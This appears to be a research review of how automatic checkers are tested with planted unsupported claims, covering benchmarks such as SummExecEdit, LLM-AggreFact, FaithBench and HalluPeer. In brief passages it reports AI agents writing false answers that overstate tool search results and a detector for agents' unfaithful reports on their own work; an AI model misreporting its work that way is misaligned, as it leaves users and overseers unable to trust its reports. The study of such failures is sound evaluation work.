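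Low agreement can therefore mean that the labellers lacked evidence, so they need the whole source from the start. Whoever settles the disputes should also work without the key. A sample of 120 pairs gives an estimate of how many labels are wrong, with a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, but it doesn't show which of the other 526 pairs are mislabelled.

It is useful to measure both how well the labellers agree with each other and how well their majority verdict agrees with the key. If the labellers agree with each other but not with the key, the generator probably didn't produce the intended kind of claim. If they don't agree with each other, the categories may be unclear, which is a familiar problem with overreach. Both figures are needed for each category, because an overall figure like GPT-4's 94.3% can hide a category at 84%.

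Checking a small number of claims by hand is also an easy way to choose between methods of generating them. *CLIPPER* (2025), a project that generates claims about books, checked 66 claims this way and found 83.3% free of errors, compared with 26.9% for a simpler method. The errors included wrong labels, duplicates and misattributed claims.

### Filtering with a second model

Relabelling thousands of claims by hand is expensive, so evaluators often have a second model label them and discard any whose new label doesn't match the key. This check is only as reliable as the second model. *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026) describes a check of claims generated from statistical tables. For 16% of the claims, at least one of two model judges did not give the label "true". The researchers examined a sample of 100 claims and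 found that the usual cause was how they had presented the data to the judge. Rounding was another cause, although the generator was allowed to round. Keeping only the claims that both judges labelled true would have removed many good ones.

The choice of filter can greatly change how many claims are kept as faulty. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's AI search tool, had two checkers judge the same 2,000 ordinary claims. MiniCheck, a small model built for fact-checking, found 28.8% unsupported, and a general-purpose model found 11.0%. An evaluator who kept only the claims that both flagged would get about 174 faulty claims (8.7%), and one who accepted either verdict would get about 622 (31.1%). The smaller set probably has cleaner labels, but it leaves out the claims that are hard to judge.

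Even a simple factual lookup can miss errors. For *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of programs that detect fake citations, researchers told GPT-5.1 to invent papers and then searched databases for them. They removed about 12% of GPT-5.1's entries for being too similar to real papers. A later audit of the whole collection still found real papers labelled as fake.

Filtering the planted claims with a model biases the test if that model is related to the checker being tested. Suppose all 200 planted claims are overreach, and Model A, used as the filter, recognises 160 of them. If the evaluator keeps only those 160, Model A's recall as a checker rises from 80% to 100%, because every claim it would have missed is gone. A checker that also catches 80% of the claims, but whose misses are unrelated to Model A's, stays at about 80%. A model from the same family as Model A probably gets some of the same advantage.

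Kwok and colleagues filtered for difficulty by keeping only the errors that GPT-4o had mistaken for the correct answer, which puts GPT-4o at a disadvantage when it takes the test. They tested it anyway, although it had also written the errors. To see whether the errors were hard only for GPT-4o, they had two Qwen models pick out the false answer in each pair, counting a success only if the model was right with the answers in both orders. The models succeeded 37.6% and 41.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This suggests that the errors are hard for other models too, but two models from one family aren't enough to confirm it. A Phi model was no use as a judge because it picked the first answer 97% of the time.

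Some errors have proved hard only for the models used to select them. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes SWAG, a multiple-choice test whose makers selected wrong answers that fooled a group of simple classifiers. A stronger model, BERT, then solved it easily.

It is safer to use a filter model from a different family than the models that wrote the claims and the models being tested. Better still, the evaluator can have people review the claims where the filter's label differs from the answer key, instead of discarding them.

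If an evaluator discards claims, readers need to know how many, from which categories and why. Suppose the evaluator discards 60 of 200 claims and a checker catches 90% of the remaining 140. If all 60 were overreach, the checker's recall on the full set could be anywhere from 63% to 93%, depending on how many of the 60 it would have caught. The lower end is quite possible, because filters are likely to remove subtle claims more often than obvious ones. The count is easy to lose when a program rewrites each claim until it passes, as in *MedFabric*.

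### Do the claims give themselves away?

Even correct labels don't make a good test if a checker can guess them from the wording. To test for this, the evaluator trains a simple classifier on claims and their labels, without the source, and tries it on claims it hasn't seen. It should score no better than always guessing the most common label would. With 200 claims, half of them faulty, random guessing will usually score between 43% and 57%. If the classifier does clearly better, the style of the claims reveals which ones were planted.

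This test comes from research on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on the SNLI sentences without the captions. It got 67% right, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label. Crowd workers had developed habits for writing each kind of sentence quickly. To write a true sentence, they often used a vaguer word, such as "animal" for "dog". They added a purpose or a descriptive detail to write one that might be true, and often used words like "nobody" to write a false one.

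Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) tried a similar classifier on ten collections in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. It did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them. The largest relative gains were on collections for which people had written sentences to order, and planted claims are also written to order.

Language models have such habits too, and theirs can be stronger. Classifiers given only the sentences written by Proebsting and Poliak's models chose the right label 86% to 96% of the time. GPT-4 used "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 of its false sentences. When one of Mistral's sentences contained "may", its label was "might be true" 98% of the time, and planted hedged inferences could have the same problem. Many of the telltale words came from the prompt. If an evaluator's prompt gives "proved" as an example of overreach,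 the generator may well use it repeatedly.

Kwok and colleagues applied the test to simulated hallucinations in MedHallu, an earlier medical benchmark. A classifier that saw only the words of the answers separated true from false with 88.1% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Another that used features such as sentence length and punctuation reached 80.4%. People had written the true answers and a model had written the false ones, so the classifiers only needed to tell human writing from a model's. For *MedFabric*, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the true answers before it altered them, and the classifiers' accuracy fell to between 31% and 56%.

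A score of 31% is suspiciously far below chance. The two answers in a pair are almost identical but have opposite labels. If only one is in the training data, a classifier may wrongly give the other the same label. This probably explains the low score, and it could also hide a real but weaker clue. Keeping both answers of a pair on the same side of the split would avoid this.

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) used a related test that compares the words of the false answer with those of a reference answer. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, the test scored 0.98 on HaluEval's simulated hallucinations and about 0.5 on two collections of answers that models had written freely. Because the test needs the correct answer, it can't show whether one could predict the labels from the claims alone.

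In a deliberately imperfect summary, one model writes both the sound and the faulty claims, so a checker can't tell them apart by author. Other clues can remain, such as length, hedges and strong verbs. Some of these are legitimate. For example, "proved" is more common in overreach, so a classifier may beat chance on that category even when the test is fair. Gururangan and colleagues recommend balancing clues across labels instead of deleting the examples that contain them. If an evaluator deletes every false sentence containing "no", the word becomes a sign that a sentence isn't false. For a summary, balancing could mean planting some overreach without strong verbs.

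Passing the test doesn't prove that the claims are free of clues. Feng and colleagues showed that a classifier that sees only one text can miss patterns that involve both. When they added the last noun of the caption to each SNLI sentence, the classifier's accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, although that noun would rarely help a person. In a summary, supported claims may share more words with the source than faulty ones do. A checker could exploit this by counting shared words, and a classifier that sees only the claims couldn't detect the pattern. An evaluator should therefore also try a program that only counts shared words.

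A low score can also come from testing on the wrong claims. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) reports that, when tested on human-written claims, classifiers trained on generated scientific claims did little better than chance, while one trained on human-written claims did much better. The generated claims may have contained clues that didn't help with human-written ones, so the classifier should be trained and tested on claims from the same generator. Testing on claims from a different generator shows whether a trained checker depends on one model's quirks. In *HalluPeer* (2026), performance stayed largely stable after such a change.

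A high score shows only that a clue exists. The checker under test may not use it, particularly if it has never trained on planted claims. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) describes a way to test this in models that locate errors in the records of AI agents. The researchers move the suspected clue within a record and leave the error in place, so any change in the model's answer must come from the clue. Similarly, if planted overreach tends to be longer than supported claims, an evaluator can lengthen some supported claims with accurate details from the source and see whether the checker starts to flag them.

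## How well do automatic checkers catch planted claims?

Results range from barely better than guessing to perfect, depending on the checker and on how subtle the planted claims are. Checkers tend to do well when a claim contradicts something definite in the source, and worse when it goes a step beyond the source or slightly changes its meaning. Few tests have separate results for inferences and exaggerations, so some of the evidence is indirect.

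### How checkers reach a verdict

Entailment models are usually small language models trained on pairs of texts. Given a source and a claim, the model estimates the probability that the source supports the claim, and the evaluator treats any claim above a threshold, often 0.5, as supported. These models are fast and cheap to run, but their output includes no explanation. An unsupported inference may get a high probability because it fits the topic and is likely to be true. An exaggeration may differ from a supported claim by one word, which might barely change the probability.

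Programs that only measure how similar two texts are have particular trouble with hedges. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) uses embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers, to compare sentences with a flat statement that Alice has admin clearance. A confident paraphrase had a similarity of 0.90, and versions with "probably", "might" or "reportedly" had 0.91 or 0.92, so a similarity score alone wouldn't reveal that a hedge had disappeared. However, a simple classifier trained on the same embeddings separated hedged from confident sentences perfectly, so a checker could presumably learn to detect hedges from embeddings.

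Prompted language models read the source, the claim and an instruction, then write a verdict. They handle paraphrase and reasoning better than small models do, but they can focus on a claim's main point and overlook its wording. In *FACTWASH*, Kwon (2026) asked two Claude models whether notes in an AI system's memory would mislead a later reader. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 24 of 26 misleading notes in a set built around unusual hedges, but only 6 of 20 in a set of real notes. Sonnet 5 caught 10 of those 20. When the models missed a misleading note, they gave reasons such as that it captured the "core fact". They had checked that the note kept the claim, but not that it kept qualifiers such as "someone said". Kwon tried only one prompt, and asking about hedges directly might work better.

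Prompted models can also miss faults that a fixed program would catch. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) tested both on 553 faults planted in research claims. The program found all of them, while language models with the same evidence found 61.8%, or 57.7% when they also had a calculator. But a program like this only works if someone can express the claim as a calculation, which nobody can do for "patients may have missed fewer days of work".

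The third kind of checker splits a summary into claims, verifies each against the source, and combines the verdicts. This helps an editor find the faulty claim, but the splitting can introduce errors. If the checker drops "over 12 weeks" when it isolates a claim about migraine days, it will judge a broader claim than the summary made. The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of claims. If a checker has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging each supported claim, independently of the others, and rejects any summary with a flagged claim, it will reject 1 − 0.95^8, or about 34%, of faultless summaries with eight claims.

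### SummExecEdit

Thorat, Laban and Wu (2024), in *SummExecEdit*, built a test of small, deliberate errors in summaries from ten domains, including news, podcasts and sales calls. They asked GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus for "executable" edits, in which the model copies the exact words to replace, gives the replacement, and explains why the result conflicts with the document. A program then makes the substitution, so the rest of the summary stays the same. For the migraine trial, a model might replace "calling for longer trials" with "planning longer trials".

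The prompt banned easy changes such as swapping numbers, dates or names, adding "not", or using an antonym. GPT-4 Turbo then removed any date, number or antonym edits that had got through. This left 2,121 faulty summaries, which the researchers combined with 2,120 faithful ones.

In a trial run, the researchers judged about 600 edits by hand. Around 49% of Claude 3 Opus's executable edits were controlled, wrong and subtle, compared with 32% when it rewrote the summary directly. For GPT-4 Turbo, the figures were 46% and 23%. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo did about equally badly both ways, so executable edits seem to help only models that can already come up with a subtle error.

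The researchers asked more than 20 language models whether each summary was consistent with its document and, if not, why. GPT-4o scored each explanation as correct (1), partly correct (0.5) or wrong (0) by comparing it with the explanation written alongside the edit. The joint score counts only errors that a model both detected and explained. The false alarm rates below follow from overall accuracy and the share of errors detected, since half the summaries are faulty.

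| Model | Planted errors detected | False alarm rate | Overall accuracy | Explanation score | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 67% | 25% | 71% | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 73% | 27% | 73% | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o | 73% | 26% | 73% | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 43% | 5% | 69% | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54% | 6% | 74% | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87% | 80% | 54% | 0.31 | 0.27 |

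Two entailment models did poorly. AlignScore reached an accuracy of 57.4% and MiniCheck 60.0%, when guessing would get 50%.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had almost the same accuracy but made different kinds of mistakes. Sonnet missed nearly half the errors and rarely raised a false alarm, while GPT-4o caught far more errors but wrongly flagged about a quarter of the faithful summaries. Llama 3.1 8B caught the most errors of any model in the table because it flagged almost everything.

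A model can also flag a faulty summary for the wrong reason. Of 350 explanations that were wrong or only partly right, 45.4% cited an unrelated part of the summary or document. A test that scores only whether the model flags a faulty summary would count these answers as correct, even though the model missed the actual error.

All the models passed the same 60 faulty summaries. When Thorat and colleagues read these, they found mainly three kinds of error:

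- ungrounded information, which the document doesn't contain
- reasoning errors, where the summary draws a wrong inference from the document
- nuanced meaning shifts, where the wording changes the sense slightly

The first two kinds overlap with unsupported inferences, and the third with overreach. The hardest errors in this test seem to be the ones a deliberately imperfect summary is supposed to contain.

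Some of the other misses may be due to wrong labels. In the trial run, 6% to 8% of the controlled executable edits by GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus left the summary consistent with its document. The filter for the full benchmark checked for trivial edits but not for harmless ones like these, so some summaries labeled faulty are probably faithful.

The study also covers only models from early 2025 or before, and there seem to be no published scores for newer ones. Current models would probably do better, but it's unclear by how much.

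A newer system did much better in a small test. In *ScientistCrew*, Nguyen and Bagci (2026) describe a team of AI agents that writes and checks scientific papers. They took a finished paper and stretched six claims beyond the evidence, for example by extending a result from one dataset to both. The system's claim auditor flagged all six in each of three runs and raised only two false alarms in 57 judgments of untouched claims. But catching six out of six is compatible with a true recall as low as about 60%, and repeating the test on the same six claims adds little evidence. Some of the planted claims were also fairly blatant, such as a comparison with other methods that nobody had run.

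### Inferences presented as facts

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) gives a separate score for inferences. Its benchmark, NyayaVerifyBench, covers AI agents that use tools such as email search and then report to a user. Of its 1,800 scenarios in four languages, 600 are clean and 1,200 contain a planted error, with 200 for each of six error types. To plant an inference presented as fact, Basu took a conclusion such as "Alice is worried about the deadline" and worded it as though the tool had returned it.

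Basu's own checker, NabaOS, keeps a record of every tool call, signed so that the agent's language model can't forge it. The model has to label each claim as tool output, an inference, a report from an outside source and so on, and the checker compares the claims and labels with the record. Basu also tested a small classifier that uses features of the response, such as the number of claims.

| Planted error | NabaOS | Classifier |
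|---|---|---|
| Tool call that never happened | 94.2% | 65% |
| "Nothing found" when there were results | 91.3% | 60% |
| Wrong fact | 89.1% | 68% |
| Wrong count | 87.6% | 71% |
| Inference presented as fact | 82.3% | 72% |
| Source that the agent never opened | 78.4% | 58% |

NabaOS did worse on inferences than on false tool calls or wrong counts because its record shows whether a search took place and how many emails came back, but not whether a claim is an inference. For that, the checker mostly relies on the model to label its inferences as inferences, and otherwise roughly compares the claim with the recorded facts. Inferences were the easiest of the six types for the classifier, which suggests that the difficulty comes from how a checker works as much as from inferences themselves.

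The numbers are approximate at best. The six types are equally common, so the overall detection rate should be the average of their individual rates, about 87%, but Basu reports 91% without explaining the difference.

The 82.3% figure measures how often NabaOS notices an inference presented as a fact, not how often it catches a bad inference. When the model labels a claim as an inference, NabaOS only checks that its premises exist. For "Alice seems stressed", it checks that the tool returned emails from Alice. The claim passes even if all of those emails are cheerful messages about lunch. Basu acknowledges that NabaOS doesn't test whether the reasoning is valid.

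An inference can fail in its premises or in the step from the premises to the conclusion. In the migraine trial, the conclusion "patients missed fewer days of work" has a true premise, because the drug group did have fewer migraine days. But the step to that conclusion rests on assumptions about participants' jobs and habits that the report doesn't support. Every unsupported inference in a good test should have a true premise, since otherwise it would be a factual error. A checker that checks only the premises will therefore accept every unsupported inference in the test.

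*PremiseCheck* (2026) addresses a parallel problem in peer review by breaking a reviewer's comment into premises and treating the comment as wrong if any of them is false. It detects factual errors about as well as GPT-5.5 does when judging the whole comment. It does worse than GPT-5.5 when the labels also count unreasonable requests as errors, because a request can be unreasonable even if everything it assumes about the paper is true.

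### Sending inferences down a separate path

The system built by Oomen and colleagues does check the reasoning that links a claim to its source. It first sorts claims by whether they need reasoning. Those that match or contradict explicit passages go to two small checkers, and the system rejects a claim only if both find it unsupported. For an inferential claim, GPT-4o gathers supporting facts and judges whether they are enough. It then writes out the argument line by line, noting which earlier lines each step depends on, and checks every step. In one example, it accepts from the source that SriLankan Airlines abandoned its air taxi service, but rejects the claim because it finds nothing to show that the rest of the fleet is all Airbus.

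The researchers tested whether sorting helps by sending all claims down one path or the other. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it flags.

| Dataset | Inferential claims | Two paths | All treated as extractive | All treated as inferential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 2.1% | 68.5 | 58.4 | 63.0 |
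| TofuEval-MediaSum | 14.4% | 66.4 | 57.8 | 65.8 |
| TofuEval-MeetingBank | 18.8% | 79.8 | 68.6 | 79.2 |
| AggreFact-XSum | 49.6% | 74.5 | 71.0 | 71.9 |
| WiCE | 58.0% | 83.7 | 80.1 | 83.0 |
| Average | | 74.6 | 67.2 | 72.6 |

The system scored higher with both paths than with either one alone on all five datasets. Oomen and colleagues attribute this to better handling of inferences, but their own figures don't fit that explanation well. It implies that treating every claim as extractive should lower scores most where inferences are common. Doing so lowered the score by only 3.5 points on XSum and 3.6 on WiCE, but by 10.1 on CNN, where about one claim in fifty is inferential. Something else in the reasoning path may be responsible for much of the gain. The scores also cover whole summaries or passages, so they don't show how many unsupported inferences the system caught.

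Bespoke-MiniCheck, a single model without separate paths, averaged 76.1 on the same datasets. The two-path system's main practical advantage may be that a person can read its argument and see where it went wrong.

### Where checkers stood in late 2026

Those five datasets are part of LLM-AggreFact, the main public benchmark for comparing checkers. It has 29,320 test claims in 11 datasets, and each claim has a source text and a human label of supported or unsupported. The claims come from ordinary model output and Wikipedia, so the errors aren't planted. A checker's headline score is the unweighted average of its balanced accuracy on the 11 datasets.

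As of 15 November 2026, the highest score was 79.51, which Hobbs and Hinson (2026) reported in *GauntletScore*. The best system on the public leaderboard, nimble-v4-max, scored 79.45. The margin of error is about one point either way, so the two are tied. The leaderboard's top five are all decision models, which appeared in 2026 and return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text.

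GauntletScore combines three models from different companies. Two are decision models, and the third is a slower general-purpose model that runs unless the first two confidently agree that the source supports the claim. A fixed formula weighs their answers, and evidence against a claim counts only if two models agree on it. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells the system, and they haven't released its code. But they froze the system before the test, ran it once, and published its verdict on every claim, so anyone can check the score.

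| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 81.9% | 77.2% | 79.5 |
| Reader A alone | 89.1% | 66.6% | 77.9 |
| Reader B alone | 88.4% | 66.3% | 77.3 |

One of the best checkers available still missed almost a quarter of unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 18% of supported ones. The readers alone scored about two points lower overall and missed a third of the unsupported claims, but they raised far fewer false alarms, so an editor who has to investigate every flag might reasonably prefer one of them. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) found a similar difference between a decision model and a large general-purpose model, which tied on accuracy but made different mistakes.

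### What the headline score hides

Even the two separate rates don't show how a checker handles inferences, because LLM-AggreFact labels an unsupported inference the same way as an invented name. If 20 of 100 unsupported claims are inferences, a checker that catches 12 inferences and 65 other claims has the same 77% recall as one that catches no inferences and 77 other claims. Only the first would help someone worried about inferences. A graded score like SmoothScore would distinguish a missing caveat from a wrong conclusion, though it wouldn't separate additions from exaggerations.

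The results for individual datasets offer some hints. The table lists GauntletScore's rates alongside the share of inferential claims that Oomen and colleagues measured.

| Dataset | Inferential claims | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 2.1% | 95.0% | 57.9% |
| TofuEval-MediaSum | 14.4% | 91.3% | 58.1% |
| TofuEval-MeetingBank | 18.8% | 88.1% | 72.7% |
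| AggreFact-XSum | 49.6% | 64.9% | 85.0% |
| WiCE | 58.0% | 71.2% | 92.7% |

GauntletScore flags more claims overall on the datasets with many inferential claims, including claims that human labellers accepted. It may struggle to tell sound inferences from unsound ones and tend to reject both. Hobbs and Hinson found that, in a sample of its errors on WiCE, it often rejected fair paraphrases or failed to confirm a claim because of a trivial missing detail. But AI agents, not people, read that sample, and the five datasets differ in too many other ways to establish the cause.

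The average looks unremarkable because it combines these opposite tendencies. It also doesn't measure GauntletScore's separate check on causal claims, which Hobbs and Hinson switched off for the benchmark.

The human labels can also be wrong. *Averaging Bias* (2026) examines summaries that people labelled faithful but in which five language models each flagged at least one sentence. These made up 2% of the faithful-labelled summaries in AggreFact-CNN and 40% in another AggreFact collection. The researchers reviewed samples of the sentences that all five models had flagged, and confirmed as unfaithful 10 of 13 in one sample and 22 of 28 in the other. Overstatement was a recurring fault, and a checker that correctly flags an overstatement in one of these summaries loses points.

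Checkers can also be stricter than human annotators about inferences. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) presents a detector for false claims in agents' reports on their own work, and some of its false alarms are on inferences that the human annotators had accepted. Whether these are really the detector's mistakes depends on the annotators' rule for accepting inferences.

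### When the checker has the same incomplete evidence

A checker can compare a claim only with the evidence it receives. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, studied a research assistant for a historical archive whose search tool returned at most 20 documents. When the assistant searched for the year 1920, the tool printed "Found 20 document(s)", although the archive held 4,772. If the assistant told the user there were exactly 20, a checker given the same output would approve the answer.

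Jeffries wrote 30 false answers about search limits, shortened lists of results, and estimates that looked exact. Three checkers judged each answer twice, once with the original tool output and once with a version that disclosed what was missing. They accepted every false answer with the original output (90 of 90 verdicts) and rejected every one with the fuller output. The wording of the output must have caused the difference, since nothing else changed. However, some of the fuller versions also included instructions, such as not to tell the user that a search term was absent, so the disclosed facts may not explain all of it.

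The fuller wording helped much less with a fourth problem, where the output didn't make clear which of two numbering systems an identifier belonged to. The number of false answers accepted fell only from 18 to 14 out of 30.

A checker's verdict can depend on the question it is asked as well as the evidence it is given. In a second experiment, Jeffries varied both, using 46 false answers that AI agents had actually written. The table shows how often checkers accepted these answers.

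| Question to the checker | Tool output only | Tool output and missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 96% | 61% |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% | 0% |

Without the facts, asking checkers about correctness made no difference because they could not know what the tool had left out. When checkers had the facts but were asked only about support, they could reasonably ignore anything outside the tool output, and many did.

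In a test with planted claims, the evaluator should give the checker the complete source and say that all of it counts as the source. Suppose a generator saw only the results of the migraine trial and wrote "The drug reduces migraine days". A checker with the same extract would probably approve this, since nothing in the extract mentions 12 weeks or the need for longer trials. The same problem can arise when a research agent works from search snippets and the checker sees only those snippets, or when a checker sees only the passage that a summary quotes. NabaOS's signed records prove what the tool returned, but they don't solve this problem because they can't show what the tool left out.

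A checker can also receive incomplete evidence from another part of its own system. In ScientistCrew, one agent lists the claims that the data support, and an auditor compares the paper with that list. The auditor accepted "Wrong training labels can cost a linear classifier accuracy" because the list included a supported claim about logistic regression, the only linear classifier in the study. Without the list, the same auditor flagged the sentence. Nguyen and Bagci then had the system also record what a study did not test. The revised auditor caught four of five overreaching sentences that people had found in finished papers, up from three. However, the researchers had already seen those sentences when they wrote the new rules.

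## Do results on planted claims carry over to errors models make unprompted?

Results on planted claims carry over only partly. A checker's score on planted claims poorly predicts its exact score on errors that models make unprompted, and the ranking of checkers holds in some comparisons but not in others. No published test seems to compare planted overreach with the overreach in ordinary summaries, so the evidence comes from other types of error and sometimes from other kinds of text.

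Checkers can keep the same ranking on unprompted errors even if their scores change. Suppose checker A catches 80% of planted overreach and checker B catches 70%, but on overreach that models produce unprompted, A catches 50% and B catches 40%. An evaluator could still use the planted test to choose the better checker, but an editor who relied on its scores would underestimate how many exaggerations will get through.

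### Checkers trained on rule-made errors

Researchers first met this problem when they trained checkers on planted errors. In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) used a program that took sentences from news articles and swapped names, numbers or pronouns, or added or removed "not". They chose these errors largely because the summarisation models of the time most often got names, numbers and pronouns wrong. The program also made correct examples, some by translating sentences into another language and back.

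This produced about a million examples, half of them faulty. FactCC, the checker trained on them, had a balanced accuracy of 74% on 503 sentences from real AI summaries, where guessing would get 50%. Checkers trained on existing collections for entailment and fact-checking got about 52%, so the planted errors were better training material. But most of FactCC's mistakes involved breaches of common sense, which are easy for people to spot but hard to write rules for.

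In *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, Goyal and Durrett (2021) measured how much worse checkers perform on real errors than on planted ones. They trained three checker designs on errors like FactCC's and on more natural errors. To get the natural errors, they took a model's tenth-best paraphrase of a correct summary, which is more likely than the best one to contain something new or wrong. They tested the checkers on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, which stay close to the article's wording, and on one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, which reword the article much more freely.

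| Training errors | Test errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | Planted in the same way | 91–98% |
| Planted | Real, CNN and Daily Mail | 64–77% |
| Planted | Real, BBC | 51–54% |
| Real, BBC | Real, BBC | 66–79% |
| Real, BBC | Real, CNN and Daily Mail | 56% at best |

The checkers detected planted errors very accurately but did barely better than chance on the BBC summaries. Goyal and Durrett explained the gap by sorting the real errors by hand. In the BBC summaries, 60% of the errors were additions from outside the article. The models had learned to add things because the summaries they were trained on were the opening sentences of BBC articles, which often contain details that the rest of the article lacks. In the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, most errors came from shortening or combining sentences. One summary put two boys in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when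 they were in hospital after a trip there.

The last row of the table shows that training on real errors didn't help either when those errors came from a different kind of summary. Within the BBC summaries, however, a checker trained only on other models' errors did about as well as one also trained on errors by the model under test. The kind of summary seems to have mattered more than which model wrote it.

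These figures probably exaggerate the problem for most of today's checkers. A checker trained on a million swapped names can learn to recognise the traces of a swap, but a general language model prompted to check a summary hasn't had that training.

### Natural test sets also disagree

How planted results compare with "the real rate" depends heavily on which real errors an evaluator chooses. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) built *FaithBench* from summaries by ten models that were fairly new at the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They kept a source passage only if five popular checkers disagreed on at least seven of its ten summaries. After they removed passages with other problems, 660 summaries of 66 passages remained.

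Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked the faulty parts of the summaries. They labeled a part "unwanted" if it was a clear error, "benign" if the passage didn't support it but a reader would accept it, and "questionable" if people could reasonably disagree about it. Checkers' balanced accuracy on these summaries ranged from 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 58% for GPT-4 Turbo.

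The selection explains much of this. Suppose five checkers all judge 75 of 100 summaries correctly and split on the other 25. A checker that gets 14 of those 25 right scores 56% on the split cases but 89% overall. Bao and colleagues warn that their rankings apply only to these hard cases. The cases seem to be hard in general, because checkers that weren't used in the selection, such as MiniCheck and GPT-4 Turbo, scored only slightly better than those that were. The selection also tends to leave out the errors that should worry an evaluator most, because a summary that fools all five checkers causes no disagreement.

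GPT-4o scored 73% on the small planted edits in SummExecEdit and 56% on *FaithBench*, whose errors were not planted. The 17-point gap can't be attributed to that difference alone, because *FaithBench* consists mostly of cases on which checkers disagreed. The labelling rules differ too. When Bao and colleagues scored checkers on *FaithBench*, they counted benign additions as acceptable, so a checker lost points for flagging a plausible inference. Comparing planted with natural errors requires labelling both by the same rule.

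*SHAM-Bench* shows how much results can differ between sets of summaries with errors that models made unprompted. It includes summaries from RAGTruth and *FaithBench*, and an older set of mostly one-sentence summaries that models wrote before 2021. The scores below are F1 for finding faulty sentences.

| | RAGTruth | *FaithBench* | Older summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of words labelled unsupported | 3% | 15% | 47% |
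| Checker trained on RAGTruth | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Checker trained on PsiloQA | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.91 |
| MiniCheck | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.89 |

The checker that ranks first on RAGTruth ranks last on the older summaries, and the reverse is true of the checker trained on PsiloQA. The researchers found that trained checkers reproduce the error rates of their training data. Few words in the RAGTruth training summaries are unsupported, so a checker trained on them flags too little elsewhere. In PsiloQA, 96% of the training examples contain an error, so a checker trained on it flags almost everything. That works well on the older summaries because 91% of them contain an error. A checker that flagged every sentence would score about as well on them.

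RAGTruth's errors are natural, so planting didn't cause its checker's trouble. But planted collections are particularly prone to the same problem, because the evaluator chooses the error rate and often sets it near half. A checker trained on such a collection, or whose threshold was tuned on it, will probably flag too much in ordinary summaries. Prompted models learn no error rate from the test material, and GPT-5-mini's scores were indeed the most even across the benchmark's six tasks.

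### From planted errors to real peer reviews

*HalluPeer*, a study of false statements about papers in peer reviews, provides the best evidence that planted errors can stand in for real ones. The researchers had a model rewrite sentences in human-written reviews to introduce errors, such as a wrong number or an overgeneralisation, and trained checkers on the results. Separately, two experts read 1,161 real reviews from the AI conference NeurIPS without seeing any checker's output and found 20 genuine errors.

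The table compares the checkers' results on these reviews with their results on NeurIPS reviews that contained planted errors. The trained checkers had learned from planted errors in reviews for a different conference. The false alarm rates for planted errors can be calculated from the reported accuracy and recall, given that about half the reviews in that set are faulty.

| Checker | Planted errors caught | False alarms, planted set | Real errors caught | False alarms, real reviews |
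|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 85% | 13% | 20 of 20 | 22.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 87% | 11% | 16 of 20 | 23.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 61% | 35% | 19 of 20 | 29.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, untrained | 92% | 80% | 20 of 20 | 33.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, untrained | Not reported | Not reported | 17 of 20 | 0.3% |

The trained Qwen3-32B caught every real error, but because so few reviews contain one, its false alarm rate of 22.1% meant that 252 of the 272 reviews it flagged were fine. A user would go through about 13 false alarms for each real error. If checking a review against its paper takes ten minutes, checking the flagged reviews would take about 45 hours, compared with about 190 hours for all 1,161. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged just 20 reviews and was right about 17 of them. Many users would surely prefer to finish in under four hours and miss three errors.

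The perfect recall is also uncertain, since catching 20 out of 20 is compatible with a true recall as low as about 86%. The same model caught 19 without training on planted errors. The clearer benefit of training was 85 fewer false alarms.

Neither rate carried over from the planted set. The trained Qwen3-32B raised more false alarms on real reviews, probably because the researchers had built the planted set from reviews whose main points matched the conference's summary of the discussion. Some real reviews, for example, repeat a paper's exaggerated claims, and the researchers found that this set off false alarms.

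More surprisingly, the untrained Qwen3-32B caught 61% of the planted errors and 95% of the real ones. The real errors may have been easier to catch. Or the two experts may have found the 20 noticeable errors and missed subtler ones, as the first annotators of *STORYSUMM* did. In that case, the checkers' true recall is lower than the table shows, and some of the "false alarms" are correct.

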